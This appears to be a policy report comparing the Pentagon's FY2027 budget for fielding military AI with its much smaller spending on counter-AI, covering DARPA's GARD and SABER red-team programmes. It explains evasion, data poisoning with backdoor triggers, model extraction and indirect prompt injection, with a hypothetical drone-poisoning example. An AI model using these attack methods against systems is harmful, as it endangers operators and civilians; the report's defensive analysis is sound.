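# Spending and effort on counter-AI compared with the fielding of military AI

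## What is being compared, and how maturity can be judged

Defence researchers and former officials often claim that armed forces are fielding artificial intelligence (AI) faster than they are developing ways to defeat an opponent's AI or protect their own. This AI includes software that picks out vehicles in drone video, steers driverless machines, and sorts or drafts text for headquarters staff. Bastian (2025), an army officer who managed a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that forces were using AI-enabled battlefield systems "without knowing the risks". In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA wrote that hostile operations against AI often change the threat faster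 than American defences can adapt.

Bastian was recruiting bidders for a programme that would help close the gap, so there is good reason to check the claim against other records. Those records are mostly American, because the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) publishes more than its counterparts. British and NATO records serve as a check. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

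Fielding may be "faster" than counter-AI in several senses, and one can be true without the others. It may get more money, its methods may be more mature, or many systems may reach the troops before anyone on their own side has tried to attack them. A gap in money alone is weak evidence that protection is inadequate. Protecting a system normally costs less than buying it, so even a force that took the danger very seriously would probably spend more on fielding. The maturity of the methods and the share of systems tested this way are better measures of whether protection is adequate, but they are harder to observe.

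### What counts as counter-AI

Counter-AI has an offensive half, defeating, which makes an opponent's AI-enabled systems fail, give wrong results or leak information, and a defensive half, hardening, which makes one's own systems resist deliberate attack. This report compares counter-AI with fielding, which means buying AI-enabled systems and delivering them to operating forces.

Others use the term differently, which matters to anyone searching documents for it. Section 6504 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques to extract information about an AI system, or to learn how to manipulate it, in order to subvert its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition covers only attacks, and Congress ordered the National Security Agency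 to set up a centre to work against them. The former CIA official, by contrast, uses the term for protection.

A Pentagon information centre encountered this ambiguity when it was asked about industry investment in "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools". Its response, *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2024), said that AI defensive tools were the best way to counter AI offensive tools. This advice is about stopping attacks that use AI, which is a different subject from attacks on AI.

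China's military uses "counter-AI warfare" in the offensive sense. Defense One (2025) describes an exercise in which the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. Firing revealed the positions of Blue's guns, and Blue lost more than half of its fire units. Decoys are far older than AI, and these deceived the sensors as well as the software, so readers can't tell from the account how much the AI contributed to the result.

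Counter-AI needs a boundary, and Bastian's slides give a usable one by sorting attacks according to their effect. A computer intrusion or electronic interference is in scope if it makes the AI itself go wrong. An ordinary intrusion is out of scope, even if the attacker used AI to carry it out. Shooting down a drone or jamming the radio link to its pilot does not count as counter-AI merely because the drone carries AI. Counting money by keyword can misclassify spending. For example, one of Bastian's planned exercises uses a drone whose developers are "hardening" it against electronic warfare by adding AI that can finish the mission without a human at the controls, which this report counts as fielding.

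One can reasonably object to separating counter-AI from ordinary cybersecurity. Analysts at the Atlantic Council argue that the vulnerabilities AI brings to armed forces are the same in kind as existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once commanders depend on the systems. If they are right, ordinary cybersecurity budgets already pay for part of the hardening, and a small separate budget for counter-AI would be weaker evidence of neglect than it looks.

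### Four ways to attack a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves out attacks that resemble traditional hacking, such as breaking into the computers that run a model, so its scope is narrower than Bastian's. Four of its attack types come up repeatedly in the military debate.

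In an evasion attack, the opponent alters the input to a working model so that the model's output is wrong. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Data poisoning happens earlier. The opponent inserts or changes some of the training data, and the resulting model misbehaves. In the backdoor variety, the model misbehaves when the input contains a pattern the opponent chose.

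Model extraction recovers details of a model's design or parameters (the numbers learned in training), typically by submitting many queries and recording the answers. Attackers often want these details to help them carry out another attack.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. This works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, explained in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions.

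The attacker may be the model's own user, or may plant the text in a document or web page that the model later reads. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method indirect prompt injection. It is the more obvious danger for an armed force, because its opponents can seldom log in to its systems.

How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but in war an attacker can learn more about a system by capturing equipment.

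### One drone and three jobs

Suppose an army wants a small drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute worked through a hypothetical target-identification system of this kind for the Modern War Institute at West Point, and most of what follows builds on their example.

The buyer must first decide whether the drone should recognise every enemy armoured vehicle or only one type from one country. The buyer then needs many images, taken in different light, from different angles, and in infrared as well as daylight. After training the model, the buyer needs developmental testing, which checks during design whether the system meets its specification, and operational testing, in which typical users try it under realistic combat conditions. The buyer must also pay for aircraft, spare parts and crews. A buyer could do all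 of this well without considering what happens when someone tries to deceive the drone.

Analysts cannot inspect every training image, so the protector needs rules about where images come from and who may change them. Before deployment, the protector runs known attacks against the model and measures how well it withstands them. An AI red team, a group with authority to attack the system as an opponent would, then has to test the whole system. Bastian marked eight points of attack on a typical system, from the scene in front of the sensor, through the data feed and the training database, to the finished model. For an autonomous drone, he planned to compare how often it completes its mission with how often it fails when a red team manipulates its inputs. A buyer would want both numbers. The protector also has to restrict who can view the model's outputs and keep track of every drone, since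 an enemy may capture any of them. When there is new training data, the protector has to repeat much of this work.

The opponent can start poisoning the training data years before the war. In the researchers' example, it paints a red star on any vehicle that foreign cameras are likely to photograph, and the model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When fighting starts, the opponent removes the stars. It can also paint them on civilian vehicles, so that the drone marks civilians as targets. For evasion, the opponent might repaint its tanks in woodland colours if the training images showed desert ones. For extraction, it could send different vehicles past the drone and note which draw a response, losing some of them in the process, or it could study a captured drone. Starck and his co-authors add a related method, inference, which reveals whether particular images were in the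 training data. If those included images of a secret new weapon, the opponent learns that the weapon is no longer secret.

The red star is a teaching example, and a buyer with images from many sources would weaken its effect. The example also leaves out that the opponent has to guess what the model learned, and often cannot see whether a trick has worked until fighting begins. Prompt injection is hardly a concern for this drone, which reads no text, but it could become one if a language model at headquarters combined the drone's reports with web pages or intercepted messages that the opponent had written to manipulate the model.

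### A scale of maturity

Someone can publish a method for blinding this drone, or for protecting it, long before any unit can use the method on demand. The later comparisons use a six-step scale to distinguish such stages. The scale was devised for this comparison and has no official standing.

| Step | What has to exist | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published idea | A paper or article that describes the method | An article proposes a paint pattern that hides tanks from the model |
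| 2. Laboratory demonstration | A result on a model under controlled conditions | Altered photographs of tanks produce wrong answers on a researcher's computer |
| 3. Working tool | Software or equipment that people other than its inventors can use | An army engineer can generate patterns, or test a model against them, without the researcher's help |
| 4. Test under field conditions | A trial against the complete system, outdoors, with ordinary users | Painted tanks cross a range while a crew flies the drone overhead |
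| 5. Trained and funded unit | A standing team with people, training and money of its own | A red team attacks each new version of the drone, or a combat unit practises hiding from enemy drones |
| 6. Routine requirement for every system | A rule that applies to all systems of the kind, and that people carry out | No such drone enters service until it has passed an attack test |

Some steps are larger than others. Going from the second step to the fourth is hard because a pattern that works on a photograph has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and despite the limits of a real camera. Laboratory results also hold up poorly over time. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke, and that one group got past 13 of them.

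A written rule does not meet the sixth step unless someone has the tools and the people to apply it. That step also fits hardening better than defeating, since an army can be good at attacking enemy systems without attacking all of them. A defeating capability at the fifth step may therefore be as mature as it needs to be. An opponent also doesn't have to go through the steps in order. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial case in which people got phishing pages past a machine-learning detector with simple cropping, masking and blurring, using none of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

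Bastian reproduces the Pentagon's own six-part sequence for cybersecurity testing, which runs from understanding a system's security requirements, through co-operative searches for weaknesses, to a full adversarial assessment. That sequence tracks one system through testing, whereas the scale above grades a practice across a whole force. A single drone could therefore pass every cybersecurity phase while counter-AI in general was at the third step of the scale.

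### Budget words

The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) began on 1 October 2025. The President sends Congress a funding request for each fiscal year. Congress often changes the figures when it votes the money, and the result is the enacted sum. A request shows what an administration wants, but the Pentagon can commit money only once it is enacted, and spending it may take more than a year. The annual defence authorisation act sets policy and authorises amounts but does not provide the authority to spend them, which regularly causes confusion. That authority comes from appropriations legislation, as the bill summary in LegiList's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* explains.

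Discretionary funding is money that Congress approves in the yearly appropriations acts. Mandatory funding comes from a separate law, such as a reconciliation bill (a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority). Mandatory money may have to last several years, so a total that mixes it with discretionary money can make spending appear to surge in one year.

A program element is a numbered line in the Pentagon's research and development budget that funds one programme or a group of related projects. Counter-AI work inside a large program element is visible only if its managers described it in recognisable terms, and an unknown amount more is in classified lines.

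### The kinds of evidence

Budgets are the firmest evidence of effort. Their main weakness is labelling, because protection that a contractor builds into a drone is counted in the price of the drone. Strategies and laws show what leaders want others to think is important, but leaders can easily make promises without funding them. Section 6504, for example, requires a new centre but specifies no funding for it.

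Auditors can demand documents that outsiders never see, but they examine only the questions assigned to them and usually publish well after the events. Reports from the testing offices give the most direct evidence of how real equipment performs, but they cover only selected programmes, and an office would want to classify the details of any weakness.

An experiment can show that an attack is possible and how often it succeeds under test conditions, but researchers mostly work on civilian models. Battlefield accounts concern military AI in actual use, but they come largely from the combatants, who have good reason to exaggerate successes and hide failures. Experts can draw on secret knowledge that no public document will confirm for years, but many of those who know most about counter-AI have a stake in it because they build it, sell it or, like Bastian in March 2025, are trying to start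 a programme.

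## What the budget asks for to field military AI

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more than Congress had provided for fiscal 2026. The request was split into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money and $350 billion of mandatory money, and most of the AI request was in the mandatory part. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a full-year defence budget, and the mandatory part had little chance of passing.

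### One heading worth $102.5 billion

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) contains the largest AI sums. It lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", 29 per cent of the whole mandatory request. That total is made up of $53.6 billion for drones, $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $0.5 billion for the lead projects of the department's January 2026 AI strategy.

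The infrastructure item pays for computers and the places that house them. Officials complain that the department wastes money by buying graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, in small unconnected clusters as needs arise. They want regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some beside the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US operations), and container-sized computers for units in the field. They call the infrastructure government-owned, although some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

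The line items divide the $46.0 billion into $29.5 billion of procurement for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, $4.2 billion of procurement for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, and $12.3 billion for that agency's operating costs. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), its general budget book for the year, adds that the intelligence agencies would share the computers. It also promises "hardened" data centres, but the word most likely refers to the buildings and gives little indication of whether the models inside would resist attack. A data centre does not by itself give soldiers anything to use, so it is debatable whether this item counts as fielding, and the choice makes a very large difference to any total.

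Officials publish almost nothing about AI-Enabled Deterrence beyond its price and a promise to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The money is in a research line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations, and outsiders can't tell whether it would pay for building AI, attacking an opponent's AI, or both. The $0.5 billion for the strategy's projects is clearly for fielding AI, since it would pay to automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

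### How much of the drone money buys AI

The Department of War calls its drone programme Drone Dominance and divides the $53.6 billion into five parts, only one of which is clearly AI. The last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions.

| Part | $ billion | What it would buy | AI or only related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport | Related |
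| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software, control layers and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together | AI |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep | Related |
| Counter-drone defence | 14.4 | Fixed and mobile defences and interceptors for more than 250 sites | Related |
| Purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, the sea surface and under water | Partly AI, in an unpublished proportion |

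Collaborative autonomy comes to about 8 per cent of the programme. If every drone in the purchases row carried AI, the share would rise to 40 per cent. That is surely too high, because a cheap attack drone that a soldier steers by video link may have no AI on board. The remaining 60 per cent supports drones or defends against them, and defence against drones isn't in itself counter-AI.

The Department of War's *Overview* also describes counter-drone money in two ways that can hardly both be right. In the summary chapter, it gives $20.6 billion for defence against uncrewed systems, including the $14.4 billion in the mandatory request. In a later chapter, it presents $20.6 billion as additional to the drone programme, covering one-way attack drones, defences against small drones, and large projects such as the MQ-25 tanker aircraft. If the summary chapter is right, $6.2 billion of counter-drone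 money lies outside the mandatory request.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon put the entire drone programme into a single research line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office in charge of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that the Pentagon also requested $1.0 billion in discretionary money for the group. Together these come to $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times the $225.9 million for fiscal 2026.

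Most of that rise comes from spending the Pentagon chose to list under the group's name. The line is in the part of the budget for developing components and prototypes, yet it would pay for leased warehouses, base defences and bulk purchases of drones. Officials also intend the drone money to last several years, whereas the $225.9 million covered only one. The $1.0 billion of yearly money is a closer match, and by that measure the group's budget would grow a little more than fourfold, which is still fast for a defence programme.

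According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department asked for mandatory money because it wanted one-time increases for certain purposes and more freedom over when to commit the funds. Both reasons fit a large initial purchase better than the running costs of a drone force, which would need crews, spare parts and new software every year.

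The group's $54.6 billion is easy to confuse with the $54.0 billion that the Department of War's *Overview* gives for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". The $54.0 billion consists of $39.2 billion from the drone programme and $14.8 billion for uncrewed systems elsewhere in the armed forces. It excludes the counter-drone defences.

### A narrow and a broad total

The department also publishes a figure of $58.5 billion for AI and for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. It lists four parts:

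- $46.0 billion for the AI infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to build AI into platforms, systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled decision tool, and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for AI research

These add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained. Elsewhere in the same book, the department describes the whole $58.5 billion simply as investment in AI. The change of label matters less than it might seem, because the department ties only the $2.3 billion to CJADC2.

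A narrow total for fielding, counting only AI that forces or their staffs would use directly, is $13.6 billion: the $6.8 billion for building AI into systems, the $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, and the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. This excludes data centres, research and every airframe. It probably also misses some fielding, since a drone's recognition software may be included in the drone's price.

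Adding the department's $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 to its $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems gives a broad total of $112.5 billion. This includes containers, training, research and remote-controlled machines without any AI. It may also count some money twice, since part of the $6.8 billion could go into uncrewed systems. Neither total includes counter-drone defences.

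| Total | Arithmetic, $ billion | Full request | If the mandatory part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6.8 + 2.3 + 4.5 | 13.6 | at most 9.1 |
| Broad | 58.5 + 54.0 | 112.5 | at most 27.3 |

The last column excludes the mandatory money identifiable in the documents: $4.5 billion from the narrow total, and $46.0 billion and $39.2 billion from the broad one. The true figures could be up to $2.9 billion lower, because the department doesn't say whether the $58.5 billion includes AI-Enabled Deterrence and the strategy's projects.

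The broad total is about eight times the narrow one, so the choice of definition can change the ratio of fielding to counter-AI spending about eightfold. The narrow total is the more cautious choice for testing the claim that fielding is far ahead. Both totals probably include some spending on hardening. Officials promise to fund the evaluation of AI tools and the testing of new autonomous systems "to expedite delivery", but do not say how much they will spend.

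### Comparison with earlier years

The Department of War's *Overview* calls the $58.5 billion historic but gives no earlier AI figure for comparison. Readers therefore have to judge growth from other budget lines, which the *Overview* gives for fiscal 2025 to 2027.

| $ billion | FY2025, actual | FY2026, enacted | FY2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 |
| Mandatory | 1.8 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
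| Supplemental | 11.8 | none | none |
| Whole Pentagon budget | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Science and technology, within the total | 18.7 | 27.8 | 25.7 |

The columns are not directly comparable. The mandatory sums for fiscal 2025 and 2026 come from a single 2025 law, and the department divided them between the two years according to its own spending plan. The $350 billion for fiscal 2027 assumes another law, which Congress had not passed. Discretionary funding is easier to compare across years. It rose by 1 per cent in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested a 28 per cent increase for fiscal 2027.

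Funding for science and technology, where new ways to attack or protect AI would usually start, would fall by 8 per cent. The department says that it moved $1.5 billion away from research it judged to be underperforming or not specific to defence, and that $6.2 billion of mandatory money in fiscal 2026 let it start some work early. The fall is thus partly an effect of timing. Even so, the request would expand buying much faster than research.

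A few uncrewed aircraft are defined the same way in both years, so their budgets can be compared. Congress enacted $2.2 billion for the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-9 Reaper and the MQ-4C Triton together in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $3.1 billion for them in fiscal 2027, counting research and procurement in both years. Part of this increase of about 40 per cent comes from buying five Reapers after a year in which the Pentagon bought none. These aircraft are a poor guide to AI, since crews on the ground control much of what they do, but their budgets suggest that funding for established programmes was growing far more slowly than the drone group's headline figure implies.

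### What Congress had done by December 2026

The committees raised little objection to the small yearly request for the drone group. The Congressional Research Service reports that by early September the House had passed a defence authorisation bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, both with the full $1.0 billion. The House Appropriations Committee had approved the same amount in its spending bill. The Senate committee's bill would restrict the group's funds, along with the defence secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

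None of these bills funded the largest of the three infrastructure lines, which the Congressional Research Service tracks as the "AI Arsenal". The Pentagon had requested no discretionary money for it, so its $29.5 billion depended entirely on reconciliation. House appropriators called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

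Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee went further in a draft bill of November 2026. According to their summary, *Defense, 2027*, the bill would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into discretionary funding. It would add $3 billion for the drone group's work and $2 billion for the task force that leads counter-drone defence, and spread the money across the services. If the $3 billion is added to the $1.0 billion request, the group's work would receive about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of the $54.6 billion.

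The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of about $1.07 trillion, almost identical to the President's request for the accounts in the bill. The money it added for drones, missiles and aircraft therefore came at the expense of other requests. The committee argued that progress in these areas depends on steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough. The argument applies fairly well to AI, since models and the computers that run them need constant upkeep.

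The reconciliation package had poorer prospects. House Republicans told Axios that it had no chance of passing without spending cuts to pay for it (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). They had 16 days left in session before the Democrats took control in January. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, still called reconciliation an option but would not claim to have the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). In early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the package appeared to have reached a dead end, even as the President insisted on the full sum.

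The 12 ordinary spending bills were also late, and none had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The President had signed a temporary measure on 2 September that funded the government until 11 December. Such measures normally continue the previous year's programmes and allow few new ones unless Congress grants exceptions. The White House had asked for exceptions for missile defence and submarines, among other things. So Congress had enacted temporary funding for fiscal 2027, but none of the $102.5 billion.

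Lawmakers could still revive parts of the request. A law-firm analysis, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), warns that losing the mandatory money would force Congress to rewrite much of the discretionary budget, because the Pentagon had placed several major programmes mostly or partly outside it. Drones would then compete with munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft for discretionary money. So would the AI infrastructure, which has no yearly request of its own.

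### Fielding that a budget total misses

The Pentagon can deploy AI without waiting for a new budget. Its GenAI.mil service gives staff access to language models from American companies. The Department of War's *Overview* describes the service as reaching the entire department, with newer models arriving in phases. Officials plan to extend AI tools to more of the department's everyday work.

The number of people who use GenAI.mil every week would be a better measure of its use than the number of accounts, because an employee may have access and never log in, or may try the service only once. The department's description of the service contains no count of users from which to calculate growth. Still, access on this scale lets a large workforce feed outside documents to a language model, and any of those documents could carry a prompt injection, a risk that the price of the service barely reflects.

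## What the budget shows for defeating and protecting AI

None of the four parts of the Pentagon's $58.5 billion AI figure is specifically for counter-AI, so any total has to start from individual programmes. The clearest examples are at DARPA, which funds early research and tries to hand the results to another organisation. The published sums for these programmes are in the millions of dollars, whereas the Pentagon requested billions for fielding AI. Part of this difference comes from how the Pentagon groups and labels its money.

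### GARD, a programme to build defences

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a DARPA programme to protect machine-learning systems from deliberate trickery. According to DARPA's web page *GARD*, attacks were growing more complex and more effective against defences, while attackers needed less knowledge of the system. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes budget documents, according to which existing defences were brittle because researchers had designed them against one attack at a time and tested them poorly. Intel led one of the GARD teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a four-year effort that Intel described as "multimillion-dollar".

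Better testing was therefore as important to GARD as better defences. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and tools so that outside researchers could measure how well a defence worked. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, later said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed its adoption of AI. CDAO could adapt them for military use.

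The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA normally runs a programme for a few years and then closes it, so the drop to zero doesn't show a loss of interest. It matters more whether the organisations that received the tools funded their use. Running a known attack against a model takes staff, computing time and access to the model, none of which a free toolkit provides. GARD reached the third step of the maturity scale, a working tool that people other than its inventors can use.

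### SABER, a programme to build a red team

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), for which Bastian was recruiting bidders in March 2025, deals with the same subject, but its purpose is to assess vulnerabilities. When a bidder asked whether DARPA also wanted defences, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme was "not interested in defense". The red team will tell the systems' owners what it finds, but the programme does not include making the systems more robust.

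SABER therefore replaces GARD only indirectly. Its attacks can help harden AI if someone else fixes the weaknesses they expose. They could also help defeat an opponent's AI, since DARPA confirmed that the program's scope included ways to attack its AI-enabled drones.

DARPA described the need for SABER in three ways of differing strength. Bastian's slides said that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist". In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said that there was no well-developed capability for testing deployed systems under operational conditions, nor a wider community to support one. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, refers only to a "limited ability" to do such testing and calls the risks "largely unknown". The web page is the safest to rely on because it leaves room for tests that few people know about. Even by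 its account, the military could seldom check whether its deployed AI would withstand an attack.

Bastian also said the Pentagon lacked four things a red team would need: adequate tools, practised procedures, a range for combining physical and digital attacks, and guidelines for certifying and using the team.

#### How the red team works

The red team consists of contractors and a government team. Some contractors invent attacks, and one builds the toolkit that combines them. The government team does its own research, writes the procedures and carries out the attacks. Separate blue teams support the experiments and supply the systems under attack, an autonomous ground vehicle and an autonomous drone.

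The red team has to gain access to a system as well as deceive it. It might break into a sensor to corrupt the images, or place a printed patch in the ground vehicle's surroundings. It also has to deal with several sensors at once. The vehicle may carry cameras, thermal imagers, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, so a pattern that fools one camera may achieve little.

Bastian planned two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow the ground vehicle as it drives itself across country. In the other, the team tries to make the drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. DARPA intends to vary the red team's knowledge of each system from full access to almost none, which should show how much the danger grows once an opponent has captured a vehicle.

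Bastian's slides give a formula for the red team's effectiveness, *R*:

*R* = 1 / (θP × *P* + θT × *T* + θC × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights (θ) add up to one. If an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 10 to 6 metres per second, *P* is 0.6. With *T* at 0.5, *C* at 0.4 and equal weights, the sum in brackets is 0.5 and *R* is 2.

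The goal for the last experiment is a score 40 per cent above the first, or 2.8 in this example. The red team could reach it by cutting time and cost by nearly half without slowing the vehicle any further, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more damaging attacks. The slides also give the drone's failure rate where the formula should use its success rate under attack. Using the failure rate would lower the score as the attacks got better, so DARPA presumably meant the success rate.

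SABER leaves out a good deal of military AI. It covers models that classify what sensors detect. DARPA ruled out language models, so the programme does not cover the prompt-injection risk in GenAI.mil. DARPA also told bidders to assume the test systems would operate alone, although it did not rule out an experiment with swarms.

DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the contracts began on 1 February 2026 and run for two years. Even if the first exercise had started that day, it would have lasted until the end of October, and Bastian's schedule allowed time for preparation first. Participants need Secret-level clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may learn little of what the red team finds.

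#### What the contracts are worth

DARPA warned bidders that SABER would have a "limited budget". HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, values Lockheed Martin's contract at up to $4,699,075. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists BAE Systems' contract at $3,888,370. Together the contracts are worth about $8.6 million over two years. DARPA had committed $3.9 million of this when nearly a fifth of that time had passed.

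Both entries record 51 bids, apparently for the competition as a whole, so DARPA did not lack willing contractors. DARPA may award more contracts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The headline's "defend" is misleading, given what DARPA told bidders.

The $8.6 million is less than SABER's full cost, because these two contracts don't cover the government team, the test sites or the blue teams' work.

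### Other programmes and budget lines

DARPA's yearly spending on SABER is hard to isolate because the agency puts many projects into one program element. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* describes an element that received $364.8 million in fiscal 2025. Work on the robustness of battlefield AI was one of eleven projects in one of the element's three parts. DARPA requested nothing for this element in fiscal 2026 and moved many of its projects to new elements. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes one of the new elements, which includes work on AI robustness but is easy to miss because its title doesn't mention AI.

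A newer programme, AI Forge, may eventually pay for more hardening research. DARPA and the National Science Foundation created it to bring universities, AI companies and government agencies together on problems that commercial developers have neglected. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, its three themes are adversarial robustness, interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does) and control (keeping the model under its operators' oversight). The organisers identified fifteen research challenges across these themes and asked researchers to respond by 22 June 2026. AI Forge was still collecting ideas at that point, and no funding figure for robustness has been published that could be included in a total.

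The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, runs the TrojAI programme, which develops ways to detect backdoors hidden in trained models. TrojAI's funding comes from the intelligence budget, for which the government publishes only overall totals.

| Programme | Purpose | Published money |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Defences against deception, and tools to test them | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024, nothing for 2025 |
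| SABER | A red team to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones | $8.6 million in two contracts, February 2026 to January 2028 |
| AI Forge | Research on three themes, including adversarial robustness | No sum for robustness |
| TrojAI | Detection of backdoors in trained models | Within the intelligence budget |

The armed services also fund research. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its list of research lines, contains three Army lines for AI and machine learning. They received a total of $68.2 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested nothing for them in fiscal 2027, though the Army may simply have moved the work, as DARPA did. None of the Army's science and technology lines has counter-AI or adversarial machine learning in its title, but the titles reveal little about the projects each line funds.

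### The ratio for fiscal 2027

Fiscal 2027 is the best year for a comparison because the two SABER contracts cover all of it. Spread evenly over two years, the $8.6 million comes to $4.3 million a year. This is the narrow count of counter-AI money. It is a minimum because it includes only contracts that openly name the subject and have a published price.

The broad count adds three items that might pay for counter-AI:

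- $2,400 million for AI-Enabled Deterrence, the item whose purpose officials have barely explained
- $296.7 million in five Army lines for electronic warfare research
- $5.6 million for a new Army line on smoke, obscurants and "target defeating" systems

Adding SABER's $4.3 million brings the total to $2,707 million. Nearly nine-tenths of that is for AI-Enabled Deterrence, which may have little to do with counter-AI. The total also leaves out classified programmes and the other services' electronic warfare, so actual counter-AI spending could still exceed it.

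The ratios below divide the fielding totals from the previous section by these two counts. If the mandatory part of the request fails, the broad count loses AI-Enabled Deterrence and falls to $307 million.

| Counter-AI count | Against narrow fielding total | Against broad fielding total |
|---|---|---|
| Full request, narrow: $4.3 million | $13.6 billion ÷ $4.3 million = 3,200 to 1 | $112.5 billion ÷ $4.3 million = 26,000 to 1 |
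| Full request, broad: $2,707 million | $13.6 billion ÷ $2.7 billion = 5 to 1 | $112.5 billion ÷ $2.7 billion = 42 to 1 |
| No mandatory money, narrow: $4.3 million | $9.1 billion ÷ $4.3 million = 2,100 to 1 | $27.3 billion ÷ $4.3 million = 6,350 to 1 |
| No mandatory money, broad: $307 million | $9.1 billion ÷ $307 million = 30 to 1 | $27.3 billion ÷ $307 million = 89 to 1 |

The ratios range from 5 to 1 up to 26,000 to 1, which is too wide to support any single figure. Those in the thousands don't show the Pentagon's real balance, because they compare part of one programme's cost with a whole department's request. If SABER's full cost were ten times the value of its contracts, the first ratio in the table would fall from 3,200 to about 320. The 5 to 1 figure is no more reliable, since it depends on counting all of AI-Enabled Deterrence as counter-AI. On every count, though, fielding gets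 several times as much money as counter-AI.

### Comparing research with research

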